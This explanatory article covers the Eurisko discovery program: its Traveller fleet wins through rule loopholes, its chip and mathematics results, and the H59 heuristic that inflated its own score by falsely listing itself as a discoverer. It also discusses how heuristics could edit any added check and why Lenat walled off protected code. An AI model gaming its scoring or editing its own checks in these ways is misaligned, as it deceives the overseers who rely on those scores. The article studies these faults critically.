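| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | Almost impossible to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | Unclear |

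Eurisko-class ships had hulls made from hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap to build. Their size, armour and weapons were nearly the opposite of those of the ships Lenat had started with.

A heuristic Eurisko produced summarized much of the design: in almost all fleet-design situations, choose a solution that is nearly, but not quite, extreme. The main ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum. They carried one of each type of small weapon other than missiles, where the obvious choices were none or many. The fleet had 96 ships out of a permitted 100. The specialist ships were exceptions, since the Wasps had the highest agility in the fleet and the Quellers had none.

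The single weapons were there to absorb damage. Lenat explained that the one laser among each main ship's fifty or so weapon batteries was otherwise useless in combat. In the 1995 discussion, Hans Rancke-Madsen worked out that this helped because the owner of a ship that took a weapon hit chose which weapon to lose, so a cheap laser could protect the missiles.

Eurisko found the unhittable ship by accident. In one simulated battle, an otherwise terrible fleet lost everything except a lifeboat, which was so small and agile that the larger ships' weapons missed it round after round. Eurisko made it a rule to include such a ship in the fleet. A very general heuristic then led it to look for something that could destroy one.

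The ship it found would have been a poor choice for anything else. It had the best possible guidance computer, the slowest possible engines and a single enormous accelerator weapon. Most players ignored that weapon because its broad beam glanced off heavy armour, but it was very easy to aim, and the lifeboats had no armour. (Lenat wrote of one lifeboat and a couple of ships to kill them, while the printed fleet has seven and three.)

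Another of Eurisko's designs exploited the way the rules counted crew. A crew hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. None of the crew sizes in the printed 1981 fleet is 101, though the figure for one class is missing. The trick may come from the 1982 fleet or from a design used only in simulation.

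Some players thought the fleet shouldn't have qualified. Kenneth Hagler pointed out in the 1995 discussion that none of its ships could make an interstellar jump without drop tanks, disposable external fuel tanks. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw and wait a month for the fleet to run out of fuel. That would be a serious weakness in a long campaign, but it didn't matter in a one-off battle, and the published conditions didn't require the fleet to be able to leave.

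Lenat readily admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes and unforeseen interactions between rules, with little application to real ships. He didn't think this was bad in itself, since the aim was to win the tournament. Some heuristics also gamed Eurisko's own scoring, which was a problem because Lenat relied on those scores. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped it, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. He suggested that its first failure to win might show that it had "arrived".

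### The 1981 battles

Lenat gave these numbers for a typical battle against a conventional fleet:

| | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 96 |
| After 1 exchange of fire | 15 | 81 |
| After 2 | 11 | 70 |
| After 4 | 1 | 46 |
| After 5 | 0 | Not given |

In the first exchange, the enemy's 20 ships sank 15 of Eurisko's (0.75 each on average), while Eurisko's 96 ships sank 5 (about 0.05 each). An enemy ship was therefore about 14 times as effective as one of Eurisko's.

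Pete explains the result by Lanchester's law, a model of combat from the First World War. If every ship can fire at any enemy, a larger fleet has two advantages. It deals more damage, and it also loses a smaller share of its strength with each ship sunk. In the model, a fleet's strength is the effectiveness of one ship multiplied by the square of the number of ships:

- Opponent: 0.75 × 20² = 300
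- Eurisko: 0.052 × 96² ≈ 480

The same model predicts that Eurisko would finish with about 59 ships. Lenat's figures imply 46 at most, so the fit is rough, but the model correctly predicts the winner. Both sides lost more ships in the third and fourth exchanges than the opening rates would suggest, perhaps because damage had built up or because Lenat's figures were approximate. "Sank" may also be imprecise, since several players have argued that missiles mostly destroyed a ship's weapons and left it floating.

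Only the first opponent seems to have fought to the end. According to Lenat, the second did some calculations and resigned without firing, and the others gave up in the first or second round of combat. Most tournament matches took two to four hours, but most of Eurisko's took a few minutes.

The opponent in the final had a similar but less extreme fleet, with heavy armour, few large weapons and low agility. It had no unhittable ship and nothing that could destroy one. Lenat told him that if Eurisko started losing, it would leave one fast ship in the line and withdraw the others for repairs, then start the battle again. It could do this as many times as necessary. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

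This final is important evidence about Eurisko because the runner-up had reached the same basic design and beaten everyone else he met. None of the published accounts names him or suggests that he had a discovery program. Eurisko's clear advantage over him was the lifeboat trick. Without it, two such fleets might have reached a stalemate. One player in *Eurisko and TCS* calculated that after about 65 rounds, two Eurisko fleets would be repairing damage as fast as they inflicted it.

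### New rules and a new fleet

The closest thing to an organiser's account is *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), a draft by Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournament play. Housman doesn't mention Lenat or Eurisko, but he reports that "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles won tournaments in 1981, against many people's expectations, and that some games went on for more than 400 turns without a result.

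His proposals correspond closely to the tricks in Lenat's fleet:

- Limit the supply of missiles, which cost and weighed nothing.
- Give every weapon some chance of hitting the "impossible to hit" ships.
- Ban repairs during a tournament.
- Remove a small battery as soon as it takes a hit, because designers were buying single batteries only to soak up damage.

The draft is good evidence that these loopholes were real and that Lenat didn't exaggerate their effect. It also suggests that others found them too, because Housman wrote of "designers" in general using single batteries in this way, and of rocks winning more than one tournament. He may have been describing people who had copied Lenat's fleet by the end of the year. However, Hobby Pages describes the other two national winners of 1981 as conventional, which is hard to reconcile with Housman's account.

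Lenat told Johnson that the organisers didn't announce the final rules for 1982 until about a week before the tournament. He said that would have been too little time for Eurisko to find a winning design in the first year, but in 1982 it had general heuristics from the year before that still applied. However, a copy of Housman's draft was in Lenat's directory on the Stanford laboratory's computer by 4 February 1982, so he had five months' notice of the changes the organisers were considering, though he may not have known which ones they would adopt.

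The organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless, and they made large weapons much cheaper. Eurisko's second fleet was very different from its first. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour, though it still had no large weapons. Lenat reported that Eurisko had used the "nearly extreme" heuristic to design a ship with practically no defence, and that the last opponent resigned without firing a shot because the fleet included such ships. Experienced players jeered at the second fleet for its lack of big guns, as they had at the first, and also for its lack of armour.

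Nobody seems to have published a full listing of the 1982 fleet. Hobby Pages and Pete both looked for one without success.

### Did the fleet sink its own ships?

The most repeated detail about the 1982 tournament is that Eurisko won by destroying its own damaged ships. Malcolm Gladwell describes this in *How David Beats Goliath* (2009), a *New Yorker* article. He writes that the new rules took account of a fleet's agility, and he quotes Lenat as saying that any damaged ship would sink itself, which would raise the fleet's agility again.

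Lenat's 1983 paper does not mention Eurisko's fleet sinking its own damaged ships. It attributes the win in the final to the offensive ships. The opponent in that match resigned before any shooting, so there were no damaged ships to sink. Players who searched the Traveller books found no rule that allowed a fleet to scuttle its ships, and one suspected that a referee had made up a ruling on the day.

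Housman's draft offers a better explanation. He proposed that players could abandon a damaged ship, which would then no longer count as part of the fleet. A note signed "BE" adds that only ships in the battle line, in the reserve or on attack runs should count towards fleet agility. If the slowest of those ships set the fleet's agility, as Pete and others assume, abandoning a slow, damaged ship would raise it. Pete suggests this would have helped the fleet keep choosing the range at which it fought.

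The tactic is plausible, and Lenat may well have remembered it correctly, though "abandon" would be more accurate than "sink". But the draft doesn't show whether the rule was in force at Origins. Nothing in the 1983 paper supports the claim that the tactic won the tournament, and Lenat's description of the final counts against it. Some retellings add that the tactic allowed Eurisko to keep its 1981 strategy, which is wrong if Lenat described the second fleet accurately.

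Gladwell's account of 1981 is even less reliable. He quotes Lenat describing "an astronomical number" of small ships with no mobility and no defence, which sank after one hit. In 1983, Lenat had described 96 ships, most of them heavily armoured. By 2009, Lenat may have been confusing this fleet with the 1982 fleet, which had no armour.

### Lenat's withdrawal

Eurisko didn't compete in 1983. Lenat told Johnson in 1984 that the organisers had been very unhappy about the second win and had "basically asked us not to compete again". He said they would discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won. In Gladwell's version, they would do so if Eurisko entered at all.

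Lenat's 1983 paper does not mention the organisers' request. He wrote that the rules for July 1983 would ban drop tanks and force a complete redesign, and ended, "We look forward to the new challenge." Most likely the organisers made their request after he had written that, or he didn't at first take it as final. Traveller players have argued over whether the request amounted to a ban, for instance in *Eurisko Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments*, a discussion that includes doomhunk. The published versions of the request all seem to go back to Lenat. He described withdrawing under pressure, but no organiser's account confirms the threat.

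### How much of the win was Eurisko's

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. He ran Eurisko overnight and read the results each morning, after about 12 hours of machine time. He deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. By his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest and caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of time.

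The split is a judgement, and Lenat gave no calculation for it. His reviews probably mattered a lot, because each design rule limited the mutations that followed, so deleting a bad one changed the rest of the search. Because of the rewards, a heuristic's Worth reflected Lenat's taste as well as its success in battle.

Lenat reported that Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours of processor time on Traveller by 1983, and Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. If both figures are right, the average battle took just under eight minutes. That is within the range of 2 to 30 minutes, but it leaves almost no time for analysing the results, so either the average was shorter or the number of battles is too high. At one review every 12 hours, Lenat would have stepped in about 110 times, or about once every 90 battles.

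Only part of this work can have come before the first tournament, unless Lenat used several machines, because a month of 12-hour nights is only 360 hours. Gladwell writes that Eurisko ran for ten hours a night on a hundred computers for about a month, which would be 30,000 hours, more than twenty times Lenat's total. He also writes that Lenat didn't steer the program in any particular direction, which is hard to reconcile with Lenat's description of his morning reviews.

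The two wins are good evidence that Lenat and Eurisko together could design better fleets than experienced players could, and could do it again when the rules changed. Luck is a poor explanation, because an entrant with an even chance in each match would have had a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all twelve.

The tournaments are much weaker evidence for Eurisko's ability to learn new heuristics. Some players in *Eurisko and TCS* think a battle simulator and a simple search would have been enough. One suggests a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the most successful designs and keeps the best results. Another doubts that Eurisko did more than let Lenat test his fleets in hundreds of battles. The unnamed runner-up of 1981 makes these objections more plausible, because he came close to the same result without Eurisko. But neither objection explains the lifeboat and the ship designed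 to destroy it, if Lenat's account of how the program found them is accurate.

The 1982 win is better evidence for Eurisko than the 1981 win. Lenat claimed that its general heuristics remained useful after the rules changed and saved it time. If so, Eurisko had learned something, which a simulator alone wouldn't explain. But Lenat had also learned from the first year, and he had a working simulator and a draft of the likely rule changes. A fair test would have been to design the 1982 fleet again without the heuristics from 1981, much as he compared two runs of H13, or to give the same simulator and computing time to a program that only made random mutations. Lenat reported no such comparison for Traveller.

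Repeating the contest now would be difficult. When someone proposed this in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked how anyone would know they had succeeded and whether an archive of tournament entries existed. The winning fleet from 1981 is in print, but testing a new program would also require the fleets that the winner defeated.

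## Chip design, mathematics and Eurisko's other domains

On 19 July 1981, two weeks after the first Traveller win, Lenat copied Eurisko's unit for the set of all ships and edited it into a unit for the set of all electronic devices, because he wanted the program to invent components for a new kind of microchip. Eurisko also worked on mathematics, Lisp programming, simulated evolution and the game of Go. None of these fields had a tournament to test the quality of the results, but an engineer could at least try to build a chip design.

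### Chips with more than one storey

Ordinary chips at the time had a single layer of transistors, but James Gibbons, an engineer at Stanford, had found a way to add more. He deposited a film of silicon on top of a finished chip, melted it with a laser so that it recrystallised well enough to hold transistors, and added more metal above. He could repeat this for further layers, but few people knew what to build with the extra layers.

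Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, reported in 1982 on six months of part-time work on the problem. People who built expert systems usually interviewed an expert and turned the answers into rules. High-rise chips had no experts yet, so Eurisko would have to find some of the rules itself. It worked in a loop:

1. Generate an arrangement of materials.
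2. Work out its output for every combination of inputs.
3. "Parse" that behaviour, which means matching it to functions the program already knows, such as AND or a flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit).
4. Evaluate the device. It might do the job of a known device in less space, time or power, or do two jobs in much less space than two separate devices.

At first Eurisko simulated electric charges moving through regions of silicon. It soon produced several standard devices, including the MOSFET, a common type of transistor. The team wasn't impressed, because they had chosen the materials and operations so that these devices would have short descriptions. To get beyond them, the program would have needed many more equations from physics and rules for when to use each one.

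Gibbons decided that this level was too detailed. The team briefly considered representing only which points were connected, but many good designs at that level had no possible physical shape. They settled on an intermediate model that represented a device as a stack of equal-sized tiles. If Eurisko found an interesting arrangement of tiles, Gibbons would look for a way to make it.

There were five kinds of tile: metal, insulator, channel, n-doped silicon and p-doped silicon. Doped silicon contains impurities that supply either electrons (n) or "holes", which are missing electrons that behave like positive charges (p). A channel tile is almost pure silicon and can carry either. Two rules covered the switches:

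- If a channel tile lies between two n-doped tiles, a high voltage on a metal tile above or below the channel connects them.
- If it lies between two p-doped tiles, a low voltage connects them.

### How much the heuristics helped

Eurisko first searched the tile arrangements without guidance. It generated a device of 3 × 3 × 3 tiles every 0.9 seconds, and the team ran it for thousands of hours on several machines over about a month. They concluded that fewer than one device in a billion was any good.

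They can't have measured that rate. At 4,000 devices an hour, even 10,000 hours would cover only 40 million. The same article later says that heuristics raised the rate of valuable devices from one in 10,000 to one in 10, and in 1983 Lenat put it at about one interesting device in 500 plausible candidates. Guided generation was also much slower, at about 30 seconds per device. The machine time needed for one good device therefore depends heavily on which figures are right:

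| Search | Reported rate | Time per good device |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Under 1 in a billion | More than 28 years |
| Unguided | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 hours |
| Guided | 1 in 500 | About 4 hours, at 30 seconds per device |
| Guided | 1 in 10 | 5 minutes |

The two middle figures imply that the heuristics made the search slightly slower. That comparison may be unfair, since "interesting" and "valuable" may be different standards and the 1-in-500 figure probably covers a longer period. Still, the published numbers don't establish how large the gain was. The guided search's discoveries in its first dozen attempts are better evidence.

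### The cross

For the guided search, the team let Eurisko use about a hundred heuristics, including all the very general ones it had accumulated in other fields. One of these suggested making a structure more symmetric. Lenat and colleagues credited it with six exceptionally valuable devices among the first twelve.

Eurisko took an ordinary switch, which has one metal tile above the channel, and added a second below it. With n-doped tiles on each side, current can pass if either metal tile is high, so the device computes OR. With p-doped tiles, current can pass if either metal tile is low, so it computes NAND, which is false only when both inputs are true. In another variation, one piece of metal controlled a switch above it and another below it.

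One of the six was an inverter, which turns a high signal into a low one and vice versa. Gibbons had already built it and published it with a colleague in 1980. When Lenat later used this inverter to illustrate one of his heuristics, he described it as the first high-rise chip anyone had successfully fabricated. He was describing Gibbons's chip, which predates Eurisko's work on the subject by a year.

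The twelfth device was the JMOS cross. It has a single channel tile in the middle, n-doped tiles on two opposite sides, p-doped tiles on the other two, and metal above and below. The two metal tiles are the inputs:

| Upper metal | Lower metal | n-doped tiles connected (OR) | p-doped tiles connected (NAND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No | Yes |
| Low | High | Yes | Yes |
| High | Low | Yes | Yes |
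| High | High | Yes | No |

When the inputs differ, electrons flow through the channel in one direction while holes flow at right angles to them. The team thought it extremely unintuitive that one small device could compute both functions at once. A single cross has seven tiles, but crosses pack side by side and on top of each other, sharing tiles with their neighbours. In a large array, each cross needs only one metal, one channel, one n-doped and one p-doped tile.

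Gibbons fabricated the cross, one of Eurisko's designs, in his laboratory in April 1982. The article gives no measurements of how well it worked. The cross then became the basic component of Eurisko's later designs, which Lenat described as extremely small and fast but difficult to make. Nearly all of the program's chip designs broke several standard layout rules. Lenat defended this by arguing that the rules are stricter than necessary because they have to guarantee a working circuit.

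Neither the article nor Lenat's 1983 papers mention a complete chip made from crosses, or anyone outside the project using them. Stefik and de Kleer (1983), in *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD*, wrote that Eurisko had "discovered several novel devices". They were not really independent judges, since Lenat thanks both for discussions in one of his papers.

Lenat gave a percentage split of the credit for Traveller but not for chips. People chose the tiles, decided how to simulate them and judged which designs mattered. They also had ideas while preparing material for the program, such as doping a region only halfway down. The project also produced a few design rules, such as running wires north–south in every second metal layer and east–west in the others. The article says "we now have" these rules but doesn't specify whether Eurisko or its users thought of them.

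### A memory cell on a Möbius strip

During a week-long run of the unguided search, Eurisko reported a remarkably small flip-flop. The team couldn't see why it should work. They had so much trouble visualising the designs that they bought coloured ceramic shower tiles to build models, and with these they found the mistake.

Eurisko had introduced a bug into its own code. One of its heuristics was to take a definition with several conditions joined by AND and study the conditions separately. Here the last condition examined a tile's neighbours, and the earlier ones checked that those neighbours lay inside the grid. When Eurisko used the last condition without these checks, it treated the leftmost column, turned upside down, as the right-hand neighbour of the rightmost column.

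A Möbius strip has such a connection, which a flat device lacks. The device would work as a flip-flop if it were built as a strip, given a half twist and joined at the ends, and it would have significantly fewer regions than a standard memory cell. Lenat and colleagues thought it was possible to build but not worth mass-producing with the methods of the time, and they don't report building one. Johnson wrote that it might be of limited use.

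### Mathematics

Eurisko started with AM's concepts from set theory and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. Including number theory, it had about 200 mathematical concepts. After about 500 hours it had considered another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. Those 200 included 11 heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot.

Lenat wrote that the program spent about half its time on finding theorems and useful concepts, a quarter on awful concepts, and a quarter on trying to create heuristics and slots. If that split applies to all 500 hours, each new heuristic or slot took about seven hours.

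Many of the results were rediscoveries, since Eurisko duplicated much of AM's work. One of the more unusual results was a relation Eurisko defined between a set and a collection of its subsets. The relation holds when repeatedly taking unions and intersections, starting from the collection, produces every subset of the set. For example, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} produce all eight subsets of {a, b, c}. Lenat noted that similar ideas are useful in topology.

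Eurisko created three of the new slots because so many of its supposedly new functions always gave the same value, returned their input unchanged, or did the same thing as the function they came from. The slots let a heuristic apply in these cases. Eurisko also produced the heuristic that if you are going to use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. This came from experience with multiplication, which is quick, and its inverse, finding every way to factor a number, which is slow.

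This is sensible advice about any function, not specifically about numbers. Lenat admitted that Eurisko found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that mathematicians had left little for a shallow search to find, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. He also revised some of its findings, for instance replacing a valid but slow factoring method with a faster one. He still hoped for new results at the edges of number theory, but reported none.

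### Lisp programming

Lenat gave Eurisko units for 200 of the most common functions in Interlisp, the version of Lisp he used. The functions included EQ and EQUAL, but he didn't specify that EQ (same object) was a stricter test than EQUAL (same contents). Eurisko discovered this by collecting examples of each.

A heuristic then suggested adding an EQ test at the start of EQUAL to save time. The test did save time, but only because a small bug in Interlisp-D, the version for Xerox's machines, made EQUAL slow to recognise that an object matches itself, which it should do almost at once. The programmers fixed the bug immediately. The discovery was modest, but new and useful, and it didn't depend on Lenat's opinion of what was interesting.

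Eurisko also produced a rule to use EQ instead of EQUAL wherever possible, but applying it to its own code mostly caused bugs. It often replaced APPEND with NCONC as well. Both join two lists, but NCONC alters the original list, which is faster but can corrupt anything else that uses that list. After enough such accidents, Eurisko defined a class of functions that were fast but dangerous.

Eurisko arrived at the concept of an atom, Lisp's term for an item that isn't a list, by searching for objects that could never be EQUAL without also being EQ. Then it began overwriting data attached to atoms and destroyed the environment it was running in. Lenat found this hard to prevent once the program had discovered how to do it.

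Eurisko also learned from removing conditions, the kind of edit that had produced the Möbius strip. It inferred that removing a condition is likely to work only when AND means "check these in any order", not when it means "check this first, because the next check may fail without it". Lenat did not say how much time Eurisko's occasional improvements to its own code saved in total.

### Evolution and Go

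In the evolution experiments, simulated animals competed and the fittest had mutated offspring. Eurisko identified which changes occurred together in successful animals and made them more likely to occur together again. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. Lenat reported that evolution was fast with these heuristics and barely progressed with random mutation, but he gave no numbers in his 1983 summary. The Traveller work lacked this kind of comparison. For Go, Eurisko had general strategies, such as the feint and the trap, that someone who didn't know the rules of Go had derived from chess and bridge. It found versions of them that applied to Go, but it never played very well.

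### How general was Eurisko?

By Lenat's account, only Traveller and chip design yielded both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics. He thought they suited the program because people had barely explored them and Eurisko could run its own experiments. The symmetry heuristic is good evidence that a general rule could be useful in a new field straight away. But the team had first spent months finding a way to describe chips so that adding one tile could produce a good device. Eurisko then adapted to this tile model within a week.

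Lenat also listed single heuristics that had worked in several fields. One rule, which makes two inputs the same, led from multiplication to squaring. In Lisp, it led to intersecting a list with itself, which removes duplicates. In Traveller, he applied it to fighters that could reach a battle without a carrier, and to warships that doubled as fuel tenders. However, he wrote that Eurisko had found the fighters more or less by accident and undervalued them, and that the rule "caused us to consider" the tenders. Some of these examples seem to be explanations he added afterwards.

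The accounts also disagree about what deserves the credit. The 1982 article credits the symmetry heuristic for the device with p-doped tiles above the metal and n-doped tiles below, while a 1983 paper credits the rule about making two things the same. The article says Eurisko invented a slot called IfSimulating during the chip work, but Lenat lists the same name among the units he and others added by hand for Traveller. The article also says Lenat noticed the unhittable lifeboat one morning and made sure the fleet included one, because Eurisko hadn't fully appreciated it.

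Lenat claimed that heuristics "previously entered in one domain" could successfully guide work in another. The chip results support this claim, but it mainly concerns rules that people had written. A program that was getting better at discovery in general would also find a heuristic in one field and use it to make discoveries in another. Lenat's closest examples are rules that Eurisko derived from more general ones and used in several fields, such as the squaring rule, which AM already had.

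## Heuristics that credited themselves with discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, labelled H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the highest possible score. Lenat recalled in 1983 that he and his colleagues were excited, but couldn't work out what made H59 so good. They monitored it and found that it added its own name as one of the discoverers whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth.

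H59 was a self-crediting heuristic, one that raised its own Worth by claiming credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat gave it a single paragraph and didn't explain how it arose. It may have needed only a small change. Eurisko already recorded which heuristic had made each new unit, so a new heuristic could copy the step that wrote a heuristic's name into that record. A mutation that dropped the condition "if this heuristic made the unit" would produce something close to H59.

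In 1981 Lenat wrote three heuristics, H61, H62 and H63, to manage simulated Traveller battles. If he numbered his heuristics in order, H59 appeared before the Traveller work, although some later accounts place it in the middle of that work.

### Four versions of the story

Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, published a slightly different account in 1984. Two more versions come from people interested in what the episode implied for other systems. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), which compares Eurisko with biological ecosystems and markets, contains one. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro wrote the other in 2008, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014).

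| Account | What the heuristic claimed | How it claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat, 1983 | New conjectures with a high Worth | Added its name as one of the discoverers |
| Johnson, 1984 | The new concepts with the highest Worth | Inserted its name in their MyCreator slots |
| Miller and Drexler, 1988 | Heuristics that Eurisko judged interesting | Listed itself as a creator |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Highly rated rules | Added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them |

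In Lenat's version, H59 acts when a conjecture appears. In Johnson's, the heuristic searches the pool of new concepts and picks out the best, so it could also get credit for discoveries Eurisko made before the heuristic existed. Johnson doesn't say whether the heuristic's name was added to the real creator's or replaced it. Replacement would do more harm, because the heuristic that made the discovery would lose its credit.

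In the last two versions, the heuristic takes credit for other heuristics, which Lenat's paragraph doesn't mention. These versions may be loose retellings, but Lenat called H59's behaviour a "generic type" of finessing and wrote that it was particularly difficult to prevent. That suggests he saw it, or expected to see it, in more than one form. For H59 itself, his account is the best evidence because he was there and wrote it down first.

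### How a false entry raises Worth

Lenat's 1983 paper doesn't include the rule Eurisko used to credit heuristics for their discoveries, so this example is made up. Suppose that whenever Eurisko rates a new concept at 800 or more, every heuristic named as its creator gains 10 points of Worth. Three heuristics, A, B and C, each start with a Worth of 500. A makes three concepts that are rated that high, and B makes two. C makes none but adds its name to all five.

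| Heuristic | Good concepts it made | Good concepts that name it | New Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 530 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 520 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 550 |

C gains as much as A and B put together. After 50 good concepts, whoever makes them, it reaches the top of the scale.

A more careful formula wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose Worth were the average rating of all the concepts that name a heuristic. A might have made ten concepts, three rated 800 and seven rated 100, for an average of 310. C adds its name only to the three rated 800, after the ratings are in, so its average is 800. Any heuristic that makes real attempts will have some failures that lower its average. Eurisko's score for how useful a unit had been also depended on how compact it was and how little processor time it had wasted. A short rule that only writes its name in a slot would score well on both.

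The false score would then affect which heuristics Eurisko ran, since it preferred those with a higher Worth, other things being equal. The rule that had led it to generalise H12 could also have picked out H59 because of its apparent successes, and produced more heuristics like it. Lenat doesn't report that this happened.

### Code that heuristics could not change

Adding a rule to check whether a named discoverer had really contributed would not have been a reliable fix, because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code. They could edit any check Lenat added, just as they edited one another. Even a random edit could disable the check, and self-crediting heuristics would then gain Worth again and Eurisko would keep them.

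Lenat therefore set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. This stops the regress, because a check placed there stays as Lenat wrote it even if the heuristics change.

Lenat didn't list what the protected area contained, and later writers describe it differently. According to Miller and Drexler, he froze certain heuristics that judged other heuristics, and also tuned sets of such heuristics by hand. Yampolskiy writes that Lenat separated the code of the reward function, which assigns scores, from the code Eurisko could change.

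Separating the scoring code would not have been enough by itself because, on Lenat's account, H59 altered the list of discoverers that Eurisko used to calculate Worth, not the calculation itself. If Lenat had locked only the calculation, H59 would still have reached 999. The protected code must also have controlled what could write to that list, or compared the names on it with a log of which heuristics had run. Lenat doesn't say which he chose, and he gives no figures on how well the repair worked.

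Even with a perfect record of authorship, a heuristic could earn credit for a concept nobody needs. It could take a highly rated concept, change a trivial detail and save the result as new. If the copy got a high rating because it resembled the original, the heuristic would be correctly credited with creating it. The protected code would be working as designed, so only a better test of a concept's value would help.

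In a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) used a chess-playing robot to illustrate this gap between a score and what its designer wants. The robot has an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly and stop playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal as what the designer wants to happen in the world, in this case winning games.

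That works for chess, where the rules determine who has won. Lenat could do something similar in Traveller, because a simulated battle had a winner. But he had no test of a mathematical concept's value to replace Worth, only heuristics that estimated it and his own opinion the next morning.

### Miller and Drexler's alternative

Miller and Drexler thought Lenat's repair defeated much of Eurisko's purpose. Protecting heuristics from modification can prevent self-reward only if every heuristic that assigns value is protected. But then the program can't improve how it judges value, and a large part of it keeps its initial design. AM had the same limitation, which Eurisko was meant to overcome.

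A ban on direct self-reward isn't enough if some judges remain unprotected. If heuristic J keeps giving heuristic K high scores, K does better when J becomes more influential. Any variant of K that passes some of its resources back to J therefore has an advantage, and the two can support each other without either crediting itself. Miller and Drexler expected such arrangements to arise spontaneously, though they reported no case in Eurisko.

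They traced the problem to Eurisko's ability to create Worth from nothing. A heuristic could give another heuristic 10 points without losing any of its own. They proposed replacing Worth with a currency that heuristics could earn and spend but not create. A heuristic would pay for processor time and for the services of other heuristics, and would owe a royalty to the heuristics that had created the ones it used.

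Suppose two useless heuristics reward each other (the numbers are again made up). Under Worth, each can give the other 10 points every round until both reach the maximum. With currency, their payments of 10 units cancel out, but each still pays, say, 1 unit per round for processor time. If they start with 100 units between them, they run out after 50 rounds, without anyone having to recognise the scheme or write a rule against it.

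Miller and Drexler's market is an elegant answer to mutual praise, but a weaker one to H59. Royalties go to a heuristic's creators, so forging the record of who they were would be profitable. Miller and Drexler would prevent this by encapsulation, which stops one part of a program from changing the contents of another. Their market therefore also depends on code that heuristics can't edit, but this code protects property and leaves judgements of value free to evolve.

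A heuristic could still sell worthless results to buyers that can't recognize them as worthless. Miller and Drexler acknowledged that no simple rule eliminates fraud, and described many of their arguments as hypotheses to test. In their design, the money ultimately comes from people outside the system, who pay for results they find useful.

In practice, Lenat was a safeguard that Eurisko's heuristics could not edit. As Miller and Drexler point out, even the protected heuristics changed over time, because Lenat changed them and decided which versions of the program to keep running. He also found H59 by looking into a score that seemed too good.

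### Rules that deleted or triggered themselves

Lenat described a second "bug" as even stranger than H59. During what he called a daring but ill-advised experiment, Eurisko wrote a heuristic saying that all heuristics written by the program were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic applied to itself, so it was one of the first to be deleted, and the deletions stopped.

In a 1984 retelling that Ralph Kenyon reproduces on his website, this was the very first rule Eurisko erased. Lenat's wording is "one of the first", which implies that Eurisko may have deleted a few other heuristics before it. The retelling also claims that Eurisko erased the rule because it had noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, a comparison Lenat does not mention.

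Lenat was right to call this lucky. If Eurisko had 100 heuristics of its own and deleted them in random order, it would on average have destroyed about 50 others before the rule reached itself. The protected code wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a rule with permission to delete heuristics could do this damage without interfering with any scores.

Other heuristics triggered themselves. According to Johnson, a mutant heuristic sometimes did little else, which put the program in an infinite loop. Miller and Drexler report, on Lenat's authority, that during long runs Eurisko consistently found new ways to enter such loops. Its records of normal running times could show that it was probably stuck, but they didn't prevent it from getting stuck in a different way next time.

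Miller and Drexler classed both the loops and H59 as parasites because all of them used up resources and returned nothing of value. That is a fair description of their effect on processor time, but the faults survive in different ways. A looping heuristic wastes time whether or not its Worth rises, and someone who looks at the running times can see that something is wrong. H59 lasted because its Worth, the measure that should have exposed it, stayed very high.

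This suggests a practical test for separating specification gaming (scoring well on the stated measure without doing what its designer intended) from an ordinary bug. A fault counts as gaming if it improved the score and the program kept it for that reason. H59 meets both conditions. The rule against machine-made heuristics fails the test because it led to its own deletion. H12′, the mutant with a loosened filter, also fails because Eurisko's records showed that it was useless.

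The memory cell that worked only on a Möbius strip is harder to classify. A bug made the design look excellent, but the search was unguided at the time, so the false result didn't steer it towards more designs that exploited the bug. The Traveller fleets fail the test because Lenat had asked for fleets that would win under the game's rules, including any loopholes.

### From "finessing" to specification gaming

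The vocabulary changed as the story spread. Lenat wrote of "finessing" an evaluation mechanism, Johnson wrote that a heuristic had "in effect" learned to cheat, and Miller and Drexler wrote of parasites. By 2014 Yampolskiy was describing it as an early case of wireheading. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats stimulate the reward area by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it incessantly and neglected food and water.

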